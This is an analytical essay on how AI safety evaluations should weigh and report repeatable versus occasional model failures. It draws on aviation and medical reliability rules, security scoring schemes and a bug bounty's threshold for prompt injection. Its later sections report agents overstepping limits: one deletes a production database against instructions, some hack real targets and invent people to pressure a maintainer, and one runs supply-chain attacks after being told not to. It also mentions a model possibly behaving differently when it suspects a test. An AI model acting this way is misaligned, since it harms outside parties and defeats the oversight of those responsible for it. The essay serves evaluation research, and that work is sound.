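The US rule for propellers, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows manufacturers to show that each individual failure has a hazardous effect no more than once in 100 million flight hours. According to the rule, "absolute proof is not possible" at this level, so manufacturers have to rely on engineering judgment, experience and sound design.

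### Does the software have to be that reliable?

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can't establish the low failure rate required of avionics software, but questions whether the software needs a rate that low. An aircraft can be safer than its software if other safeguards catch most failures and engineers fix each fault after it first appears.

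For example, one fault might cause a dangerous failure every 10 million flight hours. A fleet that flies 100 million hours would expect about ten such failures. If engineers found and fixed the fault across the whole fleet after the first failure, there would be at most one. If other safeguards also prevented an accident 99% of the time, the fleet would expect no more than 0.01 accidents from this fault, or one in 10 billion hours. This is well below the target for a catastrophic condition, even though the software's original failure rate was 100 times the target.

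The argument is persuasive for a few known kinds of fault, but its conclusion depends on how many faults there are. A hundred faults like this one could cause an accident every 100 million hours. The conclusion also depends on engineers noticing the first failure, finding its cause and fixing it without creating a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make the software, and that only a long period of operation without failure would show that it hadn't.

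They suggest a similar solution themselves, which is to design the surroundings so that nobody needs such extremely reliable software. Draft guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, didn't let a plant's designers assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needed to be safer than that, it had to have separate protection.

Another option is to give a complex system a backup so simple that it may have no faults. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in 10,000, and engineers put the chance that the backup contains any fault at one in 1,000. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in 10 million. Unlike the failure rates of two ordinary versions, these figures can be multiplied even if some inputs are hard for both systems, because whether the backup contains a fault doesn't depend on the input. But the one-in-1,000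 figure is a judgment about the design, and a mistake in the shared requirements could make both estimates too low.

The FAA defends its approach mainly by arguing that fail-safe design, with a mixture of calculation and judgment, has given acceptable safety in service. That record is good evidence for the approach as a whole, but much weaker evidence about a particular new program. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says the expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough are "so often wrong".

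### Faults that come and go

Some hardware faults appear only under certain conditions. A loose connection may fail when the aircraft vibrates but work perfectly in the workshop, so mechanics may record "no fault found". If they don't reproduce the vibration or temperature of a flight, they may never find the fault, however often they repeat the test.

The FAA expects manufacturers to look for intermittent faults before an aircraft enters service, using tests where analysis isn't enough. Its example is a short circuit that comes and goes in a signal path, so that the signal's monitor misses the failure. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion isn't enough if evidence from service indicates that the failure can happen. A credible report from a single flight might be such evidence, even if the workshop can't reproduce the fault.

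A *latent failure* is one that nobody notices when it happens, even if it is permanent. A backup pump could be broken for months before the main pump fails and the crew needs it. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate dangerous latent failures where practical. For the rest, one accepted method is to limit the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks to 1 in 1,000. If the backup pump fails on average once in 100,000 hours, mechanics would have to check it at least every 100 hours.

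If losing both pumps would be catastrophic, the main pump could then fail no more than once in a million hours, since one in 1,000 times one in a million is one in a billion. If the main pump failed once in 100,000 hours, mechanics would have to check the backup every ten hours instead. More frequent checks can therefore compensate for a less reliable part, but only if they would detect the failure.

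### Constant and variable human errors

Alphonse Chapanis in 1951 and James Reason in 1990 applied a similar distinction to people. A *constant error* is a consistent miss in one direction, like the bias of a laboratory test, and a *variable error* is scatter between attempts, like the test's imprecision. Adjusting the sights may reduce a marksman's constant error, but not the variable error.

The FAA doesn't ask manufacturers to calculate the probability of either kind of error by pilots or mechanics, because it doesn't consider this feasible. If safety depends on the crew responding to a failure, the manufacturer has to show that the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists help judge this, sometimes with simulator tests. If the manufacturer shows this, it can assume in its safety analysis that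 the crew will respond correctly. Otherwise, it has to change the crew's task or the system.

Some pilot errors that look like carelessness are caused by the cockpit's design. If two similar switches sit side by side, many pilots may press the wrong one in an emergency. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to pay particular attention to where they place switches and to put guards on some of them.

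## Should a repeatable failure weigh more than an occasional one?

Medicine and aviation treat repeatable errors differently from variable ones, but an evaluator must still decide how to rank two language model failures that cause the same number of incidents. Suppose people ask a service two types of medical question. They ask type X 100 times a day, and the model always recommends a dangerous dose. They ask type Y 100,000 times a day, and the model recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers. Each type causes an average of 100 incidents a day.

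There is a case for giving a repeatable failure more weight than an occasional one, less weight, or the same weight. There is also a case for ignoring repeatability when the harm is irreversible.

### How the two types differ

| | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per day | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that 20 answers to one question include a failure | 100% | 2% |
| Good answers lost per day by blocking the type | 0 | 99,900 |
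| Average attempts needed to get one harmful answer | 1 | 1,000 |
| People affected in a year, if the same people each ask once a day | 100 | About 30,600 |

Which type is easier to detect depends on how the tester chooses questions. One answer to an X question exposes the failure, but a tester may never think to ask one. If the service gets a million queries a day, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 Y questions but has only about a 10% chance of including an X question. A test with one answer per query therefore has about a 10% chance of exposing each failure.

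X is easier to monitor after release. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000, Y will produce about 100 false flags a day alongside 100 real ones, while X will produce only real ones. X's flagged questions will also resemble each other, which should help staff find the cause.

X is cheaper to block as well, because the model never answers it safely. Blocking Y would cost users 99,900 good answers a day. (If Y were a harmful request that the model ought to refuse anyway, blocking it would cost nothing.)

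But Y is easier to fix by drawing another answer. Suppose a checker catches 90% of dangerous answers and the service replaces each one with a new draw. Y's incidents fall from 100 a day to about 10, and nearly everyone still gets a good answer. If the service keeps redrawing X until an answer passes the checker, every user ends up with a dangerous answer, because X produces no other kind. Rabanser and colleagues similarly propose sorting agents' failures into transient errors that a retry can correct and persistent errors that reflect a blind spot.

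Confirming a repair takes far more testing for Y than for X. Twenty safe answers show that X's failure probability has fallen from 100% to at most about 14%. For Y, even 3,000 safe answers would show only that its failure probability has not risen. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 30,000.

The number of attempts matters when someone wants the harmful answer, such as instructions for making a poison. At one cent per attempt, a failure like X costs one cent to produce and a failure like Y costs $10 on average. With Y, the person also has to recognise the one useful answer among about 1,000. The expense and effort would deter most curious users, but not an attacker with software that sends the requests and checks the answers.

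The two failures also affect different people. If the same 100 people ask X every day, each gets 365 dangerous answers in a year. If the same 100,000 people ask Y every day, about 31% of them get at least one. Both cases produce about 36,500 dangerous answers a year. But the people who ask X may all have the same illness or speak the same language, so X could severely harm one group while barely changing the average failure rate. Occasional failures can also be unfair. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's AI agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts, so customers with the same claim get different decisions.

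### The case for counting only expected harm

A dangerous dose harms a patient just as much if the model usually recommends a safe one. On this view, an evaluator should multiply the probability of each failure by its severity and add up the results over all requests. The calculation already includes X's repeatability, because that is why p(x) is 1 and not 1 in 1,000. Doubling X's weight would count its 100 victims as 200. A developer who could repair only one type would then choose X even if Y harmed 150 people a day, and 50 more people would be harmed each day than if the developer had repaired Y.

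The calculation's accuracy depends on the forecast of how often people will send each request, and repeatability can change how often they do. If someone publishes an X prompt and 10,000 more people try it once, the model gives 10,000 more harmful answers, compared with about ten more if the same people try Y once. A forecast based on last month's traffic would miss this difference.

The evaluator can correct the forecast by raising the expected number of X requests, without giving each X victim extra weight. The correction may be close to zero for a dangerous dose that nobody wants, but it could be larger than the original estimate for poison instructions. Expected harm therefore seems the right starting point, provided the evaluator considers how users will respond to the failure.

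### The case for giving repeatable failures more weight

Anyone who knows about a repeatable failure can use it at will. A person who copies the prompt that triggers it from a website needs no special software, patience or skill in telling a working answer from a useless one. Every copy of the model also has the same weakness, so one discovery affects every service that uses the model, as with common-cause failures in aircraft software.

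Shared failures also defeat safeguards that depend on several people. Suppose five doctors each ask the same model about a case, follow its advice and then vote. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a majority of the doctors will be wrong less than 1% of the time. If the model instead always gives wrong advice on the same 10% of cases, all five doctors will be wrong on those cases. The average error rate is 10% both times, but the vote fails more than ten times as often when the errors are shared.

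*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), a paper about teams of people advised by an AI, warns, based on earlier work, that a systematically flawed AI can cause correlated errors among team members, so that combining their judgments no longer corrects individual mistakes.

However, every copy of the model also has the same one-in-1,000 chance of failing on Y. If a million people send Y to any service that uses the model with the same settings, about 1,000 of them will get a harmful answer. Being able to trigger a failure at will is also a matter of degree, since an attacker who can easily retry can get a harmful answer from Y within a few thousand attempts.

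The argument is more convincing when attackers get only one attempt, or when several people rely on answers to the same question. An evaluator can include both conditions in the estimate of expected harm, for example by calculating how often the doctors' vote fails instead of how often a single answer is wrong. A fixed extra weight for every repeatable failure would apply even where neither holds.

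### The case for giving repeatable failures less weight

Developers can plan around a failure that always happens in the same place. Rabanser and colleagues compare two equally accurate models, one that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks and another that fails on different tasks in each run. They argue that developers can debug the predictable model and deploy it safely with suitable guardrails, but can't do this with the unpredictable one. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by several of the same researchers, also says that unpredictable failures rule out reliable deployment.

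Suppose an agent completes 60 of an office's 100 daily tasks correctly. If it always fails on the same 40, staff can do those themselves and leave the other 60 to the agent. If it has a 60% chance of success on every task, staff have to check all 100.

People can even steer an AI away from a failure they understand. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research programme on explainable AI, describes a battle game in which researchers made the players' AI fail under specific conditions. In one version, the AI stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could position their units to draw enemies out of that corner. The review concludes that a simpler, more consistent AI may make a better teammate than a more capable one.

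These benefits depend on people learning where the AI fails, and they often don't. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) gave people an AI assistant for judging from videos whether blood vessels were flowing or stalled. Afterwards, 72% said they didn't know, or weren't sure they knew, what types of errors it made. Two groups had assistants tuned to be more accurate on one type of vessel. Of the 33 people in these groups who gave an opinion, 21 thought the assistant made equal numbers of errors on both types, and at most nine correctly identified the type with more errors.

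In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to the pattern of errors. They showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for a success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents when they were on the most complex, but this difference was not statistically significant.

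People therefore responded to the number of errors, but there was no clear sign that their location mattered. Both groups saw a regular pattern, so the experiment doesn't show whether people prefer predictable errors to unpredictable ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that future studies vary how easy the pattern is to learn.

What people have learned about an AI's failures can also go out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) considers how to update an AI without violating its users' expectations about when to trust it. Suppose an old version fails on ten known tasks, and staff check all ten. A new version fails on only two tasks, but staff have come to trust the AI on both and don't check them. Total failures fall from ten to two, but uncaught failures rise from zero to two.

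Current agents may not have a stable set of failures to learn. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 tasks involving research and files and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature 0 for models that allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often solved it in only some of the five runs, and newer models were not reliably more consistent across both sets of tasks.

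An agent could still help people divide the work if it reported low confidence on the tasks it was about to fail. On the customer-service tasks, recent models' confidence scores generally separate successes from failures better than earlier models' scores did. On the research tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found no noticeable improvement, and some of the newest models were worse.

Human review can also make occasional failures more acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but not if it acts alone. Review depends on the person noticing the failure, which may be harder when 999 of every 1,000 answers are correct.

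Ease of repair does not make a repeatable failure less serious, because the failure keeps causing harm until someone repairs it. X harms 100 people today, however simple the filter would be. If repairing X takes a day and repairing Y takes a month, the developer should repair X first because that brings the same benefit in less time.

### When one occurrence is enough

Some failures cause irreversible harm the first time they happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a live production database despite instructions forbidding it. If a database had no backup, its owner would lose the data even if the assistant might have behaved safely on a rerun. Bishop's argument that engineers can fix a software fault after it first appears works only if the first failure is tolerable.

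Averages can hide such failures. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model grade violations of an agent's rules as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. If the high-severity violation is the permanent loss of a company's records, few people would consider the two agents equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any deterioration in safety as breaking a hard constraint.

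A more realistic severity scale could solve part of the problem. If losing the records is 10,000 times as bad as a minor violation, it should get 10,000 times the weight. But people may not agree on a figure for a death or a permanent loss, and a small change in the figure could reverse the ranking of two models.

A rule that a failure must never be possible would reject every model that samples its answers without restriction, because temperature alone never reduces any output's probability to zero. The rule needs to set a maximum acceptable probability instead. Aviation guidance, for example, allows a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. An agent that performs 2,000 tasks a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying irreplaceable data on each, has about a 52% chance of doing so at least once in a year. Reducing that to 1% would require a chance of about one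 in 73 million per task.

Showing this by ordinary testing would take roughly 220 million tasks without a failure. Keeping backups, or denying the agent permission to delete anything permanently, would be far easier. The Princeton researchers consider ways to undo an agent's actions especially important where nobody checks those actions before they take effect. Such safeguards make an otherwise irreversible failure reversible, whether it happens every time or once in a million tasks.

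### The 50% bar in OpenAI's bug bounty

Some rules already take repeatability into account. OpenAI (2026) launched a public programme in March that rewards people who report safety problems in its products. One category covers *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that someone else's agent will read, such as a web page. To qualify, the attack must make the agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, and the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time".

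The 50% bar applies only to this category, so it is not a general OpenAI standard for when a failure matters. Reports of other harmful actions by agents need to show "plausible and material harm", with no stated success rate. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI runs private programmes for some of them.

OpenAI doesn't explain the figure in its announcement, but a high bar makes reports easier to check. If an attack works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of reproducing it. An attack that works 1% of the time would need about 345 attempts for the same chance. The bar also discourages people from running an attack hundreds of times and reporting the one success.

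The bar leaves out attacks that rarely work but reach many people. If 10,000 agents read a web page with an injection that works 5% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 500 of them. An injection that works 60% of the time but reaches ten agents hijacks about six, but only this less harmful attack meets the bar. An attacker can also target the same person more than once. Ten emails, each with an independent 20% chance of success, have an 89% chance of hijacking the agent at least once.

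Joshi and colleagues give an example of a prompt that is dangerous even though its failure rate is far below 50%. The greedy answer was safe, but three of 16 sampled answers were harmful, an estimated failure probability of about 19%. At that rate, another 16 answers would have a 96% chance of including at least one harmful one. With so few samples, the true probability could be anywhere from about 4% to 46%, but even at 4%, the chance of a harmful answer in 16 attempts would be nearly half. The bounty's rule wouldn't apply to this prompt because it was not a prompt injection, but an injection with a similar failure rate would probably not qualify.

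The announcement doesn't include a minimum number of attempts for a report. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has a 64% chance of succeeding at least half the time in two attempts, but only a 24% chance of doing so in 20. The threshold should therefore include a number of attempts as well as a percentage.

The 50% bar is a reasonable way to limit how many reports staff must investigate, but failures below it aren't necessarily safe to ignore. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have specific remedies, so some serious attacks that seldom work might qualify.

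### Repeatable success in security scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software weaknesses from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) defines attack complexity, one part of the score, as low when "an attacker can expect repeatable success against the vulnerable system". The *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator*, for the previous version, uses nearly the same words. Low complexity raises the severity score, so the system appears to give repeatable failures more weight.

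The current definition is narrower than this phrase suggests. In version 4.0, attack complexity measures whether the attacker has to overcome security features, such as a secret key that differs on each target. FIRST explicitly excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes. If an attack needs repeated attempts because its success depends on lucky timing, that is covered by a separate measure, attack requirements.

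If an evaluator treated random sampling like lucky timing, X would have no attack requirements under CVSS and Y would have some. But this metric has only two values, so an attack that works once in three attempts could get the same rating as one that works once in 1,000. The base score also doesn't include how many people use the affected feature, so CVSS can help describe how easy a failure is to exploit, but not how many incidents it will cause.

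OWASP, a software security organisation, does the opposite in its scoring system for AI agents, where more variable behaviour raises the score. The system starts with a weakness's CVSS score, a standard measure of severity, and adds points for ten features of the agent, including how much its actions vary for identical inputs. A deterministic agent scores 0 on this feature and a highly variable one scores 1. For a weakness with a CVSS score of 8, that difference adds only about 0.2 points under the default settings.

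OWASP's rule applies to the whole agent and CVSS to a single weakness, so they don't directly contradict each other. A weakness may be harder to exploit because attacks on it rarely work, while the agent is harder to control because its behaviour varies. But neither score includes the measured failure probability, even though OWASP argues that assessments of agents should shift from exploitability to probability.

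OWASP's scale also counts an agent with a fixed seed as deterministic. But once an attacker finds an input that works, the fixed seed may make it work every time. The agent would then get a lower score for a feature that makes a successful attack easier to repeat.

### Do the medical and aviation rules apply?

The margin formula in radiotherapy weights systematic errors more heavily than random ones because random errors partly average out over many sessions. Separate harmful answers don't average out. If a model refuses 999 people and gives the next one working instructions for a poison, the refusals don't make the instructions less dangerous. A closer comparison is radiotherapy given in a single session, where random errors can't average out.

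The radiotherapy rule fits better when software combines many answers before anyone acts on them. Suppose a hospital asks a model to estimate a patient's risk 30 times and uses the average. Random errors will mostly cancel, but if the model always underestimates the risk for older patients, averaging won't correct that. Repeatable errors would deserve more weight here because they affect the final result more.

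Aviation assigns no failure rate to software design errors because there is no accepted way to calculate one. This reason doesn't apply to a language model's failures on a single prompt, because an evaluator can estimate p(x) by drawing many answers or, if failures are rare, by using the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues. Assuming that p(x) is always 1 would discard this information and make Y appear to cause 100,000 incidents a day.

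The same difficulty arises when an evaluator wants one failure rate for all future use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the usual engineering definition of reliability requires a clear definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and stated operating conditions. They argue that agents lack all three because an agent may encounter any web page, tool or instruction, while the software and users around it keep changing. OpenAI partly solves this problem for chat by forecasting from past ChatGPT conversations, but an agent with new tools may have no comparable record of past use.

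Aviation's warning about identical copies is still useful. If two copies of a model answer a Y question independently, both will be wrong only once in a million times, but for X both will always be wrong. Across X and Y together, one copy fails on about 0.2% of requests. Both copies fail on about 0.1%, almost entirely because of X, whereas they would both fail on only about four in a million if failures were independent across all requests. A second copy therefore halves the risk instead of dividing it by 500, and a third or fourth would barely reduce it further.

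## What should an evaluation report state?

An evaluation report should state the overall failure rate and whether the failures are deterministic, recurring every time the model gets a particular question, or sampled, occurring in only some of its answers to the same question. If the report gives only a failure rate of 0.2%, a hospital can't tell whether to block one question or check every answer.

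### What current guidance asks for

The most relevant US guidance is a draft, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers tests that software runs and grades, and NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026. NIST has apparently not issued a final version yet, and following the guidance will be voluntary.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, argues that the draft treats the number of runs per test item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They use five runs per task and recommend publishing how much each task's results vary, because this shows whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. They also ask evaluators to report the worst outcomes and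 the spread of severity, and not to present a single run as proof that a model is reliable.

Five runs are enough to separate a task that always fails from one that fails half the time, but far too few to find rare failures.

The most detailed advice on settings is in *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. The network asks evaluators to document and justify temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that answers vary even at temperature 0. Evaluators should also record the reasoning effort, the company serving the model and whether safeguards were on. The network recommends running several trials per item, though it sets no minimum number. It also recommends reporting a standard error or interval for each result and checking the judge against human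 labels on a representative sample.

However, the network's document is mostly about capability tests. It leaves out safeguard testing (including automated tests of refusals), agent evaluations and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most of the experiments in the preceding sections would fall into one of those groups. Safety evaluators can easily apply the document's advice on settings and trials, but it has no advice on how to report a rare failure.

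### How institutes and developers report now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking off. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused.

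AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share | 95% limits, if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | at most 6.6% |

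The overall rate of 8.2% therefore doesn't describe any of the models well. The other five models had no failures, but they averaged only about nine runs each. A model with no failures in nine runs could still have a failure rate of up to 28%, which is higher than the rate observed for Mythos 5.

The limits in the table are also too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt made the agent believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI discloses these problems and says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

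AISI then tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, would do similar things. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment so that the tests would not harm anyone. The filters were off again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5, an older model, never did.

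Percentages like these are hard to interpret without the number of runs. A rate of 29.2% could mean 14 of 48 runs, with 95% limits of about 17% to 44%, or 140 of 480, with limits of about 25% to 33%. A model that made no attacks in 48 runs could still have a true rate of 6%, about the same as Sol's, whereas the upper limit would be 0.6% if it made none in 480.

The rate also depends on details of the simulation. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A clear "no" might have produced a different rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

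Developers usually publish their own results in a *system card*, a document on a model's tests and risks. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a simulation of internal coding tasks in which Astra got roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000. If the flags are independent, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, an increase that the total does not show.

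*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that flags for milder misbehaviour were almost equally common for both models. It also contrasts the coding simulation with tests aimed at particular failures, where Astra scored 0% and Sol scored over 50%. The post concludes that OpenAI trained away specific failures without fixing their cause, and that other explanations are hard to find. This conclusion seems too strong, because the tests measure different behaviours and Astra may have recognised some of them as tests more easily than others, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges. An upper limit beside each 0% would at least show how much the rate must have fallen.

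A report should disclose incomplete runs, as AISI did for its latest hacking test. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, again with safeguards off. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 completed runs, while an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. Eleven successes in 11 runs put the success rate above 76% with 95% confidence. That limit would be 66% if the twelfth run counted as a failure, which readers can work out only because AISI disclosed the run.

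### What to include and why

The report should begin with the settings that users get: the model version, temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, system prompt, tools and safeguards. If the evaluator tested other settings, the report should list those too, because p(x) can change with any of them. If the provider doesn't let testers choose the temperature, the report should list it as "provider default". For agents, the report should also list the compute limit, since AISI has found that raising it changes the measured capability.

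A report should list results with safeguards on and off in separate rows. The test measures what a model attempts when safeguards are off and what gets through to users when they are on. An evaluator who reported only AISI's 29.2% would tell a customer little about the public version of Astra.

The report should also state the number of prompts, the number of samples for each prompt, and the number of runs excluded, with reasons. Counts are better than percentages alone because readers can use them to calculate their own uncertainty intervals.

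An evaluation report should state the spread of p(x), which distinguishes a few repeatable failures from many occasional ones. Listing every prompt with its results is best, but an evaluator who has to keep the prompts secret can still publish how many of them failed in none, a few, most or all of their samples. The share of prompts with at least one failure in 1, 5 and 20 attempts is also useful for judging the risk from people who retry.

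A report should list greedy results in a separate row. Unless the service runs at temperature 0, a greedy answer isn't a sample of what users get, so including it with the sampled answers distorts the average. Greedy results are still worth collecting because they can be compared with older tests that used one greedy answer per prompt.

If an evaluator saw no failures, the report should state an upper limit on the failure rate along with the count. "0 of 20, at most 14%" is barely longer than "0%" and much harder to misread as proof of safety.

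To measure *judge error*, people should reread some of the answers that the judge flagged and some that it passed. If *f* is the share of safe answers that the judge wrongly flags, and *m* is the share of harmful answers that it misses, the corrected failure rate is

$$\frac{\text{observed rate}-f}{1-f-m}$$

Suppose the judge flags 2% of all answers, wrongly flags 0.5% of safe ones and misses 10% of harmful ones. The corrected rate is 0.015/0.895, or about 1.7%. If the judge instead wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers, the corrected rate would be zero, because false flags could explain the whole result.

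A report should state the number of failures at each severity grade. In an average, a large fall in minor failures could hide a new grave one, and OpenAI's coding simulation shows that different grades can change by different amounts.

The evaluator should rerun every serious failure and report the reruns separately from the original test. The evaluator chose those prompts because they had failed, so combining the two sets of results would exaggerate the failure rate.

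### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in the next two tables are invented. They describe a test of an imaginary chatbot with 500 harmful requests.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Settings tested | Same as the public service: temperature 1, top-p 0.95, standard system prompt, safeguards on |
| Samples | 500 prompts, 20 samples each, no runs excluded |
| Mean failure rate | 198 of 10,000 answers, or 2.0% (95% interval 1.0% to 2.9%) |
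| Prompts failing in 0 of 20 samples | 460 (p(x) at most 14% for each) |
| Prompts failing in 1 or 2 | 25 |
| Prompts failing in 3 to 18 | 11 |
| Prompts failing in 19 or 20 | 4 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 1, 5 and 20 attempts | 2.0%, 4.2% and 8.0% |
| Greedy decoding, one answer per prompt | 7 of 500 prompts, or 1.4% (0.6% to 2.9%) |
| Judge check, flagged answers | People reread all 210 and rejected 12 |
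| Judge check, unflagged answers | People reread 600 at random and found no failures |
| Severity of the 198 failures | 170 minor, 27 serious, 1 grave |

The four prompts that failed in 19 or 20 samples produced 79 of the 198 failures, or 40%. The developer could therefore remove a large share of the failures by fixing the model's responses to these four prompts, provided the fix also works for rewordings of them. The other 60% came from 36 prompts that failed less often.

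Even if people check 600 of the answers the judge didn't flag and find no failures, up to 0.5% of all unflagged answers could still be failures. With 9,790 unflagged answers, the judge may have missed as many as 49 failures, which would raise the mean failure rate from 2.0% to 2.5%.

The serious and grave failures came from four prompts, and the evaluator drew new answers to each:

| Prompt | Severity | Original test | New samples | 95% limits on p(x) from the new samples |
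|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Serious | 20 of 20 | 100 of 100 | at least 97% |
| 203 | Serious | 6 of 20 | 27 of 100 | 19% to 37% |
| 311 | Serious | 1 of 20 | 2 of 100 | 0.2% to 7% |
| 88 | Grave | 1 of 20 | 0 of 300 | at most 1% |

Prompt 17 is a repeatable failure, and prompt 203 is a frequent one. A reader who saw only "27 serious answers" couldn't tell that 20 came from the same prompt. The table also sorts the failures better than a single cutoff would. Under a 50% threshold like the one in OpenAI's bug bounty, only prompt 17 would count.

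### A grave failure that nobody can reproduce

Prompt 88 is the hardest result to report. It produced one grave failure in 20 samples, then none in 300 more. The report should include the failure, because the model did give that answer, but it probably shouldn't state a 5% failure rate, which ignores the 300 later samples.

Suppose all 500 prompts had the same one-in-10,000 chance of a grave failure. A test of 10,000 answers, 20 per prompt, would find one failure on average, and it could be on any prompt. That prompt would appear to fail 5% of the time, which is 500 times the true rate. Even with the new samples included, its observed rate of 1 in 320 would be about 30 times the true rate.

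Evaluators can avoid this by giving two figures. For prompt 88, p(x) is at most about 1%, based on the new samples. For the test as a whole, the rate of grave failures is 1 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800 if the answers are independent. Over a million similar requests, that means from about three incidents to more than 500. This range is too wide to justify either an alarming forecast or a claim that the failure won't happen again.

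An entry in the report might read:

> One of 10,000 answers contained working instructions for a poison, which two chemists confirmed were dangerous. The testers drew 300 more answers to the same prompt under the same settings, on three different days, and found no harmful ones, so the model probably gives a harmful answer to this prompt less than 1% of the time. The cause is unknown. The full log includes the time, the model version and the complete answer.

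Evaluators should check the original answer before any reruns, because a failure that never recurs may have been a false flag. Something may also have changed in the meantime, such as the model version, the system prompt or a web page that the agent read. If so, the reruns tested different conditions and the 1% limit doesn't apply to the original ones. Evaluators can look for such changes in the logs, and the network's guidance recommends keeping full logs for both the model and the judge.

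Some serious failures can't be rerun. AISI couldn't reasonably repeat its July exercise on the open internet, where an agent might again target real people, and it had worked with GitHub to remove the accounts and files that earlier agents had left. Its simulations for GPT-6 Astra were a safer substitute, but they used a different model under different conditions. AISI claimed only that the behaviour in the original incident was "possible, sustained, and new" and deserved attention. This is a good way to report a failure whose probability is unknown.

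An evaluator may still have to decide whether a single grave failure should delay a release. The FDA presumes that a malfunction will recur, and the same presumption seems reasonable here until someone finds the cause or shows that the failure is rare enough to accept. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who can usually draw far more samples than an outside tester.

### How many samples per prompt?

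Reporting settings, exclusions, a separate greedy row and upper limits adds little work, because it requires at most one extra greedy answer per prompt. Repeated samples and human checks of the judge require much more work.

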